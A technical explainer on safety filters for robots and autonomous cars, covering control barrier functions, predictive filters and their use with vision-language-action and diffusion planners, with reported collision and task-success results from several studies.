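Most robots have more than one motor, so many actions may satisfy the condition. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method now in general use, in which a computer solves a small optimisation problem at every control cycle. In a safety filter, the problem is

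minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(p(x) + q(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u within the actuator limits.

The system moves according to ẋ = p(x) + q(x)u, where the action u enters linearly, as it does for many robots and vehicles. The left side of the inequality is ḣ, which is therefore also linear in u. Because the objective is a sum of squares, the optimization problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in well under a millisecond for a system with a few motors.

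Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person standing still and is now 0.8 metres away. Let h be the distance minus 0.5 metres, so h is now 0.3 metres. With γ = 1, the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. The planner outputs a velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the person and 0.6 m/s sideways. The closest permitted action reduces the speed towards the person to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot begins to pass the person instead of stopping.

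### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

Using a barrier function takes little computation, but finding one is hard. For the car, the most obvious choice is h = d, since the car must not hit the obstacle, but this fails because the rate of change of d is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration. The filter therefore can't adjust anything in its condition. With γ = 1, the condition is v ≤ d, which permits any acceleration until the distance in metres falls below the speed in metres per second. If the planner keeps accelerating at 1 m/s², this happens after 0.9 seconds, when the car is 15.9 metres from the obstacle and needs 21 metres to stop.

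One remedy is to differentiate h until the action appears. The distance d must be differentiated twice, and the filter then requires d̈ ≥ −k₁d − k₂ḋ, where the engineer chooses the constants k₁ and k₂. Ames and colleagues used this method to make a simulated two-legged robot called DURUS walk across stepping stones. Two such constraints kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so that it always landed on a stone.

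However, the method doesn't account for the limits of the motors or brakes. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the car's acceleration may be at most d − 2v. At 20 metres and 15 m/s, the car could still stop in time by braking fully, but the condition requires it to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than its brakes can produce.

Limited actuators can also make it impossible to stay inside the set the engineer wanted. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) illustrates this with an unstable system that has a single state variable. A balancing robot has the same problem when it leans too far for its motor to bring it upright. It hasn't fallen yet, but no barrier function can make that angle safe, so the engineer has to find a smaller set that leaves out all such states.

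Ames and colleagues give a general method for constructing h. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin the system would have during that manoeuvre if it started from state x. For a braking car this gives d − v²/(2b), the function used above. For most robots no such formula exists, so a computer must simulate the manoeuvre. The quadratic program also requires the derivative of h with respect to each state variable, and computing these derivatives takes more simulation as the number of variables grows.

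A computer can also search for h among polynomials. A polynomial is never negative if it can be written as a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, and software can look for such expressions automatically. Researchers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way. The method needs polynomial equations of motion, and it takes a lot of computation when they are large.

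There is probably no fast general method for finding a barrier function. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) proves that even checking whether a given polynomial is a valid barrier function is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all large cases. The proof turns any polynomial into a candidate barrier function that is valid only if the polynomial is never negative, and checking whether a polynomial is ever negative was already known to be NP-hard. Barrier functions therefore tend to come from a formula for a simple system or from someone's insight into a particular machine, and they often describe a safe set much smaller than the largest possible one.

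The two constructions can also be used together. If the value function V is smooth, it is itself a valid barrier function for the largest safe set. But V often isn't smooth. For example, it may have a crease where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and the quadratic program has no well-defined slope to use there.

### Predictive filters

At each control cycle, a predictive filter checks whether one particular state is safe by simulating what the fallback would do from there, instead of describing the safe set in advance. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit definition of the safe set. The filter needs a terminal set, a small set of states that are plainly safe, such as being parked.

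The simplest version is model predictive shielding, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes for planners trained by trial and error. The filter simulates one step of the planner's action, then the fallback until the system reaches the terminal set. If no simulated state lies in the failure set, the filter allows the planner's action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback. The lorry example used the same check, with a formula in place of the simulation.

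The terminal set can be tiny, because the simulated manoeuvre only has to end in it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft flying near another one. Certain elliptical paths carry the spacecraft around its neighbour indefinitely with the engines off, and any such ellipse that keeps the required distance can serve as the terminal set.

The method also works in unmapped places. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that treats space as free only if its sensors have shown it to be empty. The filter passes an action only if the robot could afterwards brake to a stop inside that space. As the robot moves, it sees more free space and can go faster. It never hits anything, provided its sensors never mistake an obstacle for free space and nothing else moves. A precomputed value function couldn't do this, because the obstacles are unknown until the robot arrives.

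Simulating one fixed manoeuvre is cheap but can be needlessly restrictive, since a car that cannot stop in time may still be able to swerve. A predictive safety filter therefore searches for a manoeuvre. At each cycle it solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_planner‖² over u₀, …, u_{T−1}, subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), no x_i in the failure set, every u_i within the actuator limits, and x_T in the terminal set.

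The filter plans T steps ahead but applies only the first action, u₀. If some safe plan begins with the planner's action, u₀ is that action. Otherwise, the filter changes the planner's action as little as possible.

Each plan also serves as a backup in case the computer finds no solution at the next cycle. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter then follows the remaining steps of the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set, and tries again at each cycle. If every attempt fails, the system ends up in the terminal set, where it can stay.

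A predictive filter has to solve a planning problem while the robot is moving. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem is a quadratic program when the system's equations and constraints are linear. For most robots they aren't, and the problem is harder, so the computer may get stuck on a poor plan or run out of time. A barrier-function filter needs less computation because it looks only one step ahead, and so does a filter with a stored value function, because it only looks up a number.

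The horizon T must also be long enough. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated car that can brake at 5 m/s², with a horizon of 1.5 seconds. Even on an empty road, the filter can't approve speeds above 7.5 m/s, because the car couldn't stop within the horizon. The car in the main example needs a horizon of at least 2.5 seconds. Longer horizons enlarge the safe set, but predictions become less accurate further ahead. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so engineers add a margin in case the system enters the failure set between two of them.

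*Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020) combines prediction with barrier functions. The filter simulates the fallback for a few seconds, calculates a barrier condition from the result, and then picks the nearest permitted action. The engineer only has to supply a fallback that stabilises the system, which is usually much easier to design than a barrier function. Gurriet applied the method to a Segway, a drone, an industrial robot arm and a leg exoskeleton.

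### Switching compared with optimising

A switching filter is easier to build and check than an optimising one. The monitor only needs to approve or reject an action, and the fallback can be a single well-tested manoeuvre. The filter doesn't need a measure of how close two actions are, and it leaves the planner's actions unchanged until the last moment. Its drawback is that it intervenes abruptly.

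Suppose the planner in the main example keeps proposing an acceleration of 1 m/s². A switching filter with the largest safe set does nothing for 0.63 seconds, while the car speeds up to 15.6 m/s. It then brakes at the full 6 m/s² for 2.6 seconds, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. Passengers would much prefer an optimising filter with γ = 1, which brakes from the start, at 1.5 m/s². Its braking builds to about 4.9 m/s² after two and a half seconds and then eases off. After three seconds the car is 1.2 metres from the obstacle and moving at 2.7 m/s, and it keeps approaching ever more slowly.

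Hess and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, in which a car 8 metres from an obstacle coasts towards it at 6 m/s. With their settings, the switching filter begins to brake 3.6 metres from the obstacle and the optimising filter 6.6 metres from it. Their predictive filter also optimises, but it brakes about as late and as hard as the switching filter. The smoothness therefore comes from the decay rate, which makes the filter act before it has to, and not from choosing the nearest action alone.

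To intervene gently, the optimising filter overrode an acceleration that would have been safe for another 0.63 seconds, which is a false refusal by the strict definition. A driver might have had a good reason to keep accelerating, for example to change lanes. Designers of switching filters have to decide when to return control to the planner. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish filters that return it as soon as the state is safe again from filters that keep the fallback running until some release condition holds. Returning control immediately can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which engineers call chatter.

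### Why the planner can be arbitrarily bad

Hsu and colleagues show that the guarantees of all three constructions follow from one theorem about a fallback π, a monitor Δ and a rule φ that gives the filter's output.

The monitor assigns a number Δ(x, u) to each state x and action u, and approves the action if the number is zero or more. It must approve an action only if x is not a failure and, for every disturbance within the bounds, the action leads to a state from which the fallback can prevent failure forever. It may reject some safe actions.

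The filter has to meet one further condition. In any state where the monitor approves the fallback's action, it must also approve the filter's output, whatever the planner proposed:

if Δ(x, π(x)) ≥ 0, then Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every u.

The theorem is that if the monitor approves the fallback in the starting state, the system never enters the failure set, whichever planner is used.

The proof is by induction. At the start the monitor approves the fallback, so it also approves the filter's output. By the definition of the monitor, the fallback can then prevent failure forever from the next state. The fallback is still available there, so the same argument applies at every later step.

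This argument has a small gap. An overcautious monitor might reject the fallback in the new state even though it would work, and the filter's condition then places no limit on the filter's output. Always applying the fallback in this situation closes the gap. The fallback is safe from that state whether or not the monitor can confirm it, and it leads only to states from which it is also safe.

The theorem covers all three constructions. With Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, Δ is the worst-case value V in the next state. With a barrier function, Δ is the smaller of h and ḣ + α(h), and the fallback is the action that increases h fastest, although the filter may never use it. With model predictive shielding, Δ is positive if the simulation reaches the terminal set safely and negative if it doesn't.

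The proof doesn't depend on any property of the planner, so it stays valid when engineers retrain or replace the planner. It holds even if the planner outputs random numbers or was written to cause a crash.

The safety guarantee depends on the filter rather than the planner. The filter's model must include everything that the system and its surroundings might do, such as braking poorly on a wet road, and its fallback must work in every state where the filter relies on it. The filter also needs an accurate state. If the sensors overestimate the distance to the obstacle by 3 metres, h is too large by 3 metres. If they report 15 m/s when the true speed is 16 m/s, h is too large by about 2.6 metres. The system must also start in a state that the monitor can approve, so engineers can't expect a guarantee if they switch the filter on in the middle of a skid.

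The theorem also says nothing about getting the task done, so a car that stays parked satisfies it.

### When no action is permitted

Under the theorem's assumptions, the filter always has at least one acceptable action, the fallback. In practice, the quadratic program solver sometimes reports that the problem is infeasible (no action satisfies all the constraints), but the robot still needs a command within milliseconds.

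One cause is a barrier function that isn't valid for the real actuators, like the one that required 10 m/s² from brakes capable of 6. Another is a disturbance that has pushed the system out of the safe set. If the car is moving at 15 m/s and h has fallen to −1 metre, the condition requires braking at 6.4 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier function can bring a system back after such a push, but this works only if the actuators are strong enough.

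Constraints can also conflict even though each is valid on its own. Suppose a robot can move only forwards or backwards along a corridor, and one person is walking towards it from each end at 1 m/s. The robot must keep a minimum distance from each person and has 0.4 metres to spare on both sides. With γ = 1, the constraint for the person in front requires the robot to move backwards at 0.6 m/s or more, and the constraint for the person behind requires it to move forwards at 0.6 m/s or more. It cannot do both. Zhao and colleagues warn that engineers often check barrier functions one at a time and miss such conflicts.

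The best remedy is to rule out conflicts during design by finding one safe set and one fallback that satisfy all the constraints together. A filter that simulates its fallback does this automatically, because it checks every constraint along the same simulated path. In the corridor, however, no fallback can help if the people keep walking, so the designer has to change the specification, for example by assuming that people will stop for a stationary robot.

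For the remaining cases, engineers let the filter violate a constraint. They replace a constraint such as c(x, u) ≤ 0 with c(x, u) ≤ ε, where the slack ε is zero or more, and add a penalty on ε to the quantity being minimised. A solution then always exists, as long as every constraint the actuators might be unable to meet has its own slack.

The form of the penalty affects whether the filter violates a limit it could meet. In the braking example, the planner proposes +1 and the limit is −1.5. With a penalty of 100ε², the filter exceeds the limit by about 0.025 m/s² because the penalty for very small violations is almost zero. With a penalty of λε, where λ is at least 5 in this example, it meets the limit exactly. Schoellig and colleagues recommend combining the two. The linear part prevents violations when the constraints can be met, and the squared part discourages large ones when they can't.

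A designer can also use the penalties to set priorities. If violating a minimum distance carries a much larger penalty than violating a comfort limit, the filter gives up comfort first. When h is −1 metre, a heavily penalised slack makes the car brake at its full 6 m/s². The car still hits the obstacle, but at about 3.5 m/s instead of 15 m/s or more.

Predictive filters can have the same problem, since even a small difference between the model and the real system can leave them without a valid plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem, with enough slack in its constraints that it always has a solution. Solving it gives a measure of how far the system is from a state where the original problem would be solvable. They prove that this measure acts as a barrier function, so following the second plan brings the system back towards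 such states. The system may still violate its constraints on the way back.

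## Connecting the filter to a generative planner

A safety filter's guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can use the filter to correct a generative planner's finished actions, as they would with any controller. Generative planners can also produce many proposals for one scene, which lets a filter reject the unsafe ones and keep a safe one. Since these planners build each proposal in small steps, a filter can also correct a proposal before it is finished.

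### Correcting the finished action

A vision-language-action model for a robot arm usually outputs a chunk, a short list of future actions, such as ten gripper movements covering half a second. Just before the robot makes each movement, the filter measures the robot's state and solves the quadratic program from the previous section, with that movement as the planner's action.

This arrangement keeps the full guarantee if the barrier function is valid and the state is accurate. It also reacts quickly, because it can still change the remaining movements when an obstacle appears halfway through a chunk. The same approach works for cars. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) corrects a driving planner's actions up to 40 times a second to keep the car inside road boundaries of any shape.

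The drawback is that the filter and the planner aren't coordinated. The filter checks only the next movement, so it may be late to steer the arm away, and the planner can't account for the correction until it produces its next chunk. By then the arm may be in a position unlike any in the planner's training data, which can make the robot fail the task.

Getting the state is the harder problem. The barrier function needs the positions and shapes of obstacles, but the planner works from camera images and never outputs a list of them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, AEGIS, that gets this information in several stages. At the start of a task, a vision-language model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector then draws a box around that object. Depth measurements turn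 the pixels in the box into points in space, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the decay rate is 10 per second. At a gap of two centimetres, the gripper may therefore approach at up to 20 centimetres per second.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the perception stages pick the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Their procedure doesn't ensure full enclosure, because it discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements. If some of those points belong to the object, part of it may stick out of the ellipsoid.

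The AEGIS filter was tested on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark its developers made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. It has 32 scenes with 50 episodes each, and an episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than about a millimetre. The planner was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that uses flow matching. The arm collided in 82.9 per cent of episodes without the filter and 31.1 per cent with it. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles in front of the things it was meant to pick up. Solving the quadratic program added only 0.36 milliseconds per step.

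The filter has a collision-avoidance proof, but the arm still collides in almost a third of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to the perception stages, which sometimes pick the wrong object or underestimate its size, and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard.

### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so its guarantee no longer holds if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this with obstacles that move for a second and a half and then stop. Averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76 per cent of these episodes without a filter. With a filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but no updates, it still collided in 71 per cent.

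The KNOWS filter guards only the gripper. The software fits a shape to each movable object at the start and doesn't change it afterwards. At every step, a segmentation model outlines the objects in the camera image, and depth measurements give their new positions. The whole process takes 49 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period, which leaves almost no room for a slow frame. With the filter, the robot collided in 27 per cent of runs. Task success was 69 per cent both with and without it.

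KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is supposed to touch. It identifies that object from the planner's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of the image. Park and colleagues found that one small component of π0.5 attends mainly to the object the arm is about to reach. The filter exempts that object, or none if no object clearly stands out.

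This is clever and takes less than a millisecond, but it weakens the guarantee. The theorem in the previous section holds however bad the planner is, because nothing in the monitor depends on the planner. Here, a planner that heads for a wine glass by mistake will probably also attend to the glass, and the filter will then exempt it. Basing the exemption on the instruction alone would avoid this, but the filter would need another way to detect when the robot has moved on from the cup to the shelf.

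*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects more of the arm, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. As in AEGIS, a vision-language model identifies the hazard at the start and depth images give its shape. The software then updates the hazard's position every fifth step using optical flow, which tracks how small patches of the image shift between frames. On a laptop processor, the barrier calculation takes about 2 milliseconds and the tracking takes 3 to 4.

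Over six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent and task success fell from 62.9 to 61.4 per cent. In tests on a real arm, with a person carrying the hazard, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. The arm completed the task in 11 filtered episodes and 13 unfiltered ones.

Agarwal also tested whether imperfect perception causes the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped, the filtered arm collided in 22.4 per cent of episodes. Given the hazard's exact shape and motion, which no real robot could know, it still collided in 18.4 per cent. Better perception would therefore prevent only a small share of the collisions in this test.

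Some of the remaining collisions probably come from the filter. Its barrier condition leaves out the hazard's speed, which was 5 centimetres per second in these tests. With a decay rate of 10 per second, an arm in the hazard's path would not retreat as fast as the hazard approached until the ellipsoids overlapped by about 5 millimetres. The filter also predicts the motion of the wrist and forearm only approximately. If the quadratic program has no solution, meaning the filter has found no safe action, the robot carries out the planner's action unfiltered. Agarwal describes the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

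Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, guard the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They don't fit a shape to each obstacle. Their software divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks the occupied ones and computes one barrier function for all the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface,

where f is negative everywhere. The solution is smooth, positive in free space and zero at the obstacles, as a barrier function should be. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 2 metres and f = −2, it is h = x(2 − x), which is zero at both walls and largest halfway between them.

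The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points spread over the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points so that none can pass between the points. The software uses a grid with one-centimetre cells near the task and three-centimetre cells elsewhere, because a fine grid over the whole workspace would take too long to solve. Each update takes about 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 262 milliseconds for one-centimetre cells throughout.

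On SafeLIBERO, the collision rate fell from 76.9 to 8.8 per cent. Without points on the held object, it was 23.3 per cent. In these simulations the filter had noiseless perception and the obstacle's true label. On a real arm, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supply the map, and the guarantee holds only if the map shows every obstacle as at least its true size. The software erases the target object from the map to let the robot pick it up, so a wrong detection could erase an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated the real system while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, but they give no collision rate for it.

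| Filter | What it guards | Source of obstacle positions | Test | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | Cameras with depth, at the start only | SafeLIBERO | 82.9%, 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% | 0.36 ms, excluding perception |
| KNOWS | Gripper | Cameras with depth, every step | SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles | 76%, 27% | 69%, 69% | 49 ms, including perception |
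| Multi-link | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Cameras with depth at the start, then optical flow | SafeLIBERO scenes in six conditions, mostly moving | 65.6%, 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% | About 2 ms, plus 3 to 4 ms for tracking every fifth step |
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | Simulator in the test, laser scanners and cameras on the real arm | SafeLIBERO | 76.9%, 8.8% | 49.1%, 55.5% | 8.5 ms, excluding mapping |

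The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. AEGIS collided in 30.8 per cent of static episodes when Agarwal ran it, and in 27.0 per cent when Wilkinson and colleagues ran it with changes to the collision check and the perception. In Wilkinson and colleagues' test, AEGIS completed 68.1 per cent of tasks and VLPSA 55.5 per cent, but the share of episodes with both a completed task and no collision was about the same, at 54.4 and 52.1 per cent. VLPSA therefore turned many collisions into unfinished tasks. Avoiding a collision is usually worth leaving the task unfinished if the obstacle is a person's hand, but perhaps not if it is a milk carton.

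### Sampling many trajectories and rejecting the unsafe ones

A filter can also take several trajectories from the planner and choose among them. It simulates each one, followed by the fallback, and discards any that would enter the failure set. If any remain, the robot follows the one that best serves the task. If none remain, the filter uses the fallback.

The simulation has to include the fallback because a collision-free trajectory can still leave the car unable to stop in time. With the fallback included, the check is a monitor like those in the previous section, and the same guarantee applies. The robot also receives a trajectory that the planner produced, rather than one the filter has modified. The drawback is the computation needed to generate and check all the samples.

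Suppose each sample has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance that 16 samples are all unsafe is

0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.0033,

or about 0.3 per cent. A car that plans twice a second would then resort to its fallback about 24 times an hour, which is too often for comfortable driving. With 32 samples the chance drops to about one in 90,000, or once every twelve hours or so.

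These figures hold only if the samples are independent, and in practice they aren't. Each sample starts from different random numbers, but all use the same interpretation of the scene. If the planner's image encoder misses a cyclist, every trajectory may hit the cyclist. If this happens in 2 per cent of scenes, at least 2 per cent of batches contain no safe trajectory, however many samples the planner draws.

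The 30 per cent figure alone does not show how often all 16 samples fail together. In the extreme case where every sample is safe in 30 per cent of scenes and none is safe in the rest, a sample picked at random is still safe 30 per cent of the time. However, all 16 samples fail together in 70 per cent of scenes instead of 0.3 per cent. Developers therefore need to measure how often whole batches fail, scene by scene.

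Samples from driving planners do seem to resemble one another. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) reports that a planner's candidate trajectories overlap heavily and cover a narrow range of the possible trajectories. Most of the candidates were free of collisions, so their similarity did no harm in ordinary scenes, but it leaves few alternatives when the usual trajectory is wrong.

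A perception error is worse when it affects the safety check as well as the planner. Many recent driving planners use one network to generate candidate trajectories and a second to score them. In a typical design, described in *RiSE-Drive* (2026), an encoder compresses the images from several cameras into a short list of numerical summaries, called scene tokens. The generator turns these tokens into trajectories, and the scorer predicts the safety, comfort and progress of each. In both *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced the design, and *CLOVER* (2026), the scorer reads the same tokens as the generator. If the cyclist is missing from the tokens, the generator produces a trajectory through the cyclist, the scorer rates it as safe, and the car doesn't switch to its fallback.

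*DiffVLA++* (2025) partly separates the two. A different perception network predicts the drivable area from the front camera, and the software discards any trajectory that leaves it. The two networks can make different mistakes, although dirt on the front camera could cause errors in both. The software then gives each remaining trajectory a weighted sum of predicted scores, with a weight of 4 for avoiding collisions and 6 for driving in the correct direction. High scores elsewhere can outweigh a low score for avoiding collisions, so this last stage doesn't work as a safety filter. A guarantee requires a strict pass-or-fail collision check with its own model of motion, preferably using a sensor that the planner doesn't rely on, such as radar.

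### Imposing the constraint during generation

If no sample is safe, or all the safe ones are poor, the filter can instead guide the planner toward generating a safe trajectory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the best-known early method, *SafeDiffuser*, on mazes, simulated walking robots and a robot arm.

SafeDiffuser treats the denoising process as if it were a moving system. The waypoints of the unfinished trajectory are the state, and the change that the network proposes at each step is the action. Before applying the change, the software solves

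minimise ‖w − w_planner‖² subject to ∇h(x_k)·w_k ≥ −α(h(x_k)) for every waypoint k,

where w_planner is the network's proposed change, w_k is the part of the corrected change that moves waypoint x_k, and h is positive outside the obstacles. This is the optimising filter from the previous section, except that the "time" in it counts denoising steps instead of seconds.

The waypoints start out random, so many lie inside obstacles, where h is negative. The condition forces h to rise, which pushes these waypoints towards the edge. If each step removes at least a tenth of the remaining violation, a waypoint 40 centimetres inside an obstacle is within about 2 millimetres of the edge after 50 steps. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the waypoints satisfy the constraints by the end of the process with probability almost 1.

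The constraint can also make the path worse. Suppose the random starting points lie on both sides of a wall. Once a waypoint is outside the wall, the constraint stops it from crossing to the other side, even if the network would move it there. The finished path may then jump across the wall, even though every waypoint is in free space. Xiao and colleagues call such places local traps and offer two remedies. One gives each constraint some slack, which shrinks to zero as the process ends. The other starts with a looser boundary and gradually tightens it. Both let the waypoints cross obstacles early on, when the path is still mostly noise.

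Later methods change when the correction happens. *Safe Flow Matching* (2025) brought barrier functions to flow-matching planners. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) generates a complete path before correcting it, because constraints during generation can leave paths unfinished near obstacles. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a predictive controller at every denoising step, so that the path also satisfies the robot's dynamics.

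Two projects in 2026 applied the idea to vision-language-action models. Sinaei, Wu and Ebeigbe (2026), in *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, constrain all the actions in a chunk at once. They combine the separate constraints into one smooth barrier function, which has roughly the form

h = −(1/κ) log(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + … + e^(−κhₙ)).

The combined value h is always slightly below the smallest of the individual values, so keeping h non-negative satisfies every constraint. This makes the filter somewhat more cautious than necessary, by a margin of at most log(n)/κ. The same optimisation can also limit joint speeds and smooth the motion.

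In more than 150 trials on a small real arm, the unfiltered planner stayed outside the forbidden region 15 per cent of the time, an external filter raised this to 68 per cent, and the constrained planner achieved 100 per cent. Task success was 75, 68 and 77 per cent respectively. The researchers defined the forbidden regions, a plane above the table and a sphere, by hand, so the trials did not test perception. If about a third of the trials used the constrained planner, its true violation rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The external filter's poor result is surprising, since a correct barrier function should be able to keep an arm above a fixed plane. It may reflect how the researchers built that filter more than any general weakness of external filters.

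*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) uses the same π0.5 model and SafeLIBERO benchmark as AEGIS. At each of the ten flow steps, the software predicts the gripper's path by adding up the velocities in the unfinished chunk. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the software finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that restores a safe distance, and the next flow step starts from the corrected version. A predicted collision ten movements ahead can therefore change the first movement. Each correction takes under a millisecond.

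They report collisions in 17.2 per cent of episodes, against 22.1 per cent for AEGIS, and task success of 81.6 per cent against 68.1. On the longest tasks, success was 76.8 per cent against 43.8. But the comparison favours their method. Their method took exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures, which match those Hu and colleagues published for movements without rotation, come from runs that used cameras. Some of their episodes also ran longer, averaging 484 steps on one task, whereas Hu and colleagues stopped theirs at 300. Planning the correction over a whole chunk is still sensible, and the gain on long tasks is large, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that planning.

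All these methods need access to the planner's internal steps. An engineer who can only send a planner images and receive actions has to use one of the other two connections.

### Why a safe plan can still lead to unsafe motion

SafeDiffuser's guarantee applies to the list of waypoints at the end of the denoising process. It does not ensure that the robot can move from one waypoint to the next. Suppose a car's waypoints are a tenth of a second apart and the constraint pushes one of them half a metre sideways to clear a parked van, leaving its neighbours in place. To pass through that point, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about 100 m/s², roughly ten times what its tyres can provide, so it will miss the waypoint and may hit the van.

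A plan can also be unsafe between waypoints. At 20 m/s these waypoints are two metres apart, so a signpost could stand between two of them. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions, which amounts to adding a filter on the finished action.

Correcting a plan does not guarantee that the robot moves safely. In tests by English and colleagues, the arm still collided in about one episode in six, even though their software corrected every chunk using exact obstacle positions. The constraint covered only the gripper, approximated its shape, and assumed that it follows commanded velocities perfectly.

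*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) tries to close this gap for a driving planner by applying the constraint to simulated motion. At each denoising step, the software estimates the finished trajectory and simulates a car following it with realistic steering. It keeps the steering fixed and changes only the speed, choosing the value closest to the planned one that satisfies a barrier condition for each nearby vehicle. It then replaces the estimate with the corrected motion, adds back the appropriate amount of noise, and continues denoising. Because the path stays the same, the car slows down for an oncoming vehicle instead of swerving into another lane.

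They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that recreates recorded traffic and lets the simulated vehicles react to the car. In 68 scenarios where the original diffusion planner always crashed, the filtered one crashed in 10.3 per cent, and three versions of SafeDiffuser crashed in 79 to 89 per cent. Because these scenarios were chosen for the original planner's failures, any change to that planner would look good on them, so ordinary scenarios are a useful check. On those, the benchmark's overall driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, and on a harder set it rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

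When Ku and Lyu applied their correction only once, to the finished trajectory, the crash rate was 16.9 per cent and planning took 1.5 times as long as without a filter. Applying it at every denoising step reduced the rate to 10.3 per cent, but planning took five times as long as without a filter. That left only two plans a second, so a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres between plans. The single correction achieved most of the reduction in crashes. When Ku and Lyu kept the repeated corrections but left out the realistic model of the car's motion, the crash rate was 21.3 per cent.

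Ku and Lyu prove that a permitted speed always exists, since the car can choose zero, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a real car at 15 m/s can't stop within one planning step. Their barrier function measures only the gap and leaves out stopping distance, the same flaw that made h = d unsuitable in the previous section. The proof also treats the other vehicle as stationary at each instant, but stopping doesn't help if that vehicle keeps coming. Finally, the filter takes the other vehicles' future positions from the planner's own forecasts, so bad forecasts can make it permit unsafe speeds. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining crashes to simulated cars that crowd in from all sides, which may explain some of them.

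A safer design combines a constraint during generation with a filter that checks each action immediately before execution. The constraint corrects the plan early and gently, and the filter handles tracking errors and obstacles that have moved since the plan was made. *SafeFlowMPC* takes a related approach, using flow matching to propose motions and online optimisation to enforce safety. It has run on a real robot arm, including for handing objects to a person.

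### Training the planner to be safer

The alternative to a filter is safety training, which changes the planner itself. SafeVLA, a 2025 method that Hu and colleagues discuss, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In constrained versions of reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a reward for the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour, and training seeks

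the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ c,

where c is a limit that the developers choose. A limit on the average permits violations in individual cases. If a collision costs 1 and c is 0.05, a planner that collides in one attempt in twenty meets the requirement. Even a limit of zero would apply only to the situations in training.

Another option is to train the planner on recordings of people avoiding obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues cite LIBERO-Safety, a 2026 benchmark for physical and common-sense hazards, as evidence that planners trained this way become less safe when objects are rearranged or obstacles have unfamiliar shapes. A geometric filter should do best in these cases, because a barrier function works the same way for a new arrangement as for an old one.

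However, training adds no delay while the robot is running, and it doesn't require a designer to express every hazard as a distance. A planner can learn to carry a full cup slowly, whereas a filter that checks only for collisions won't prevent a spill. A trained planner can also choose a route around an obstacle from the beginning, which a filter that corrects one movement at a time can't do.

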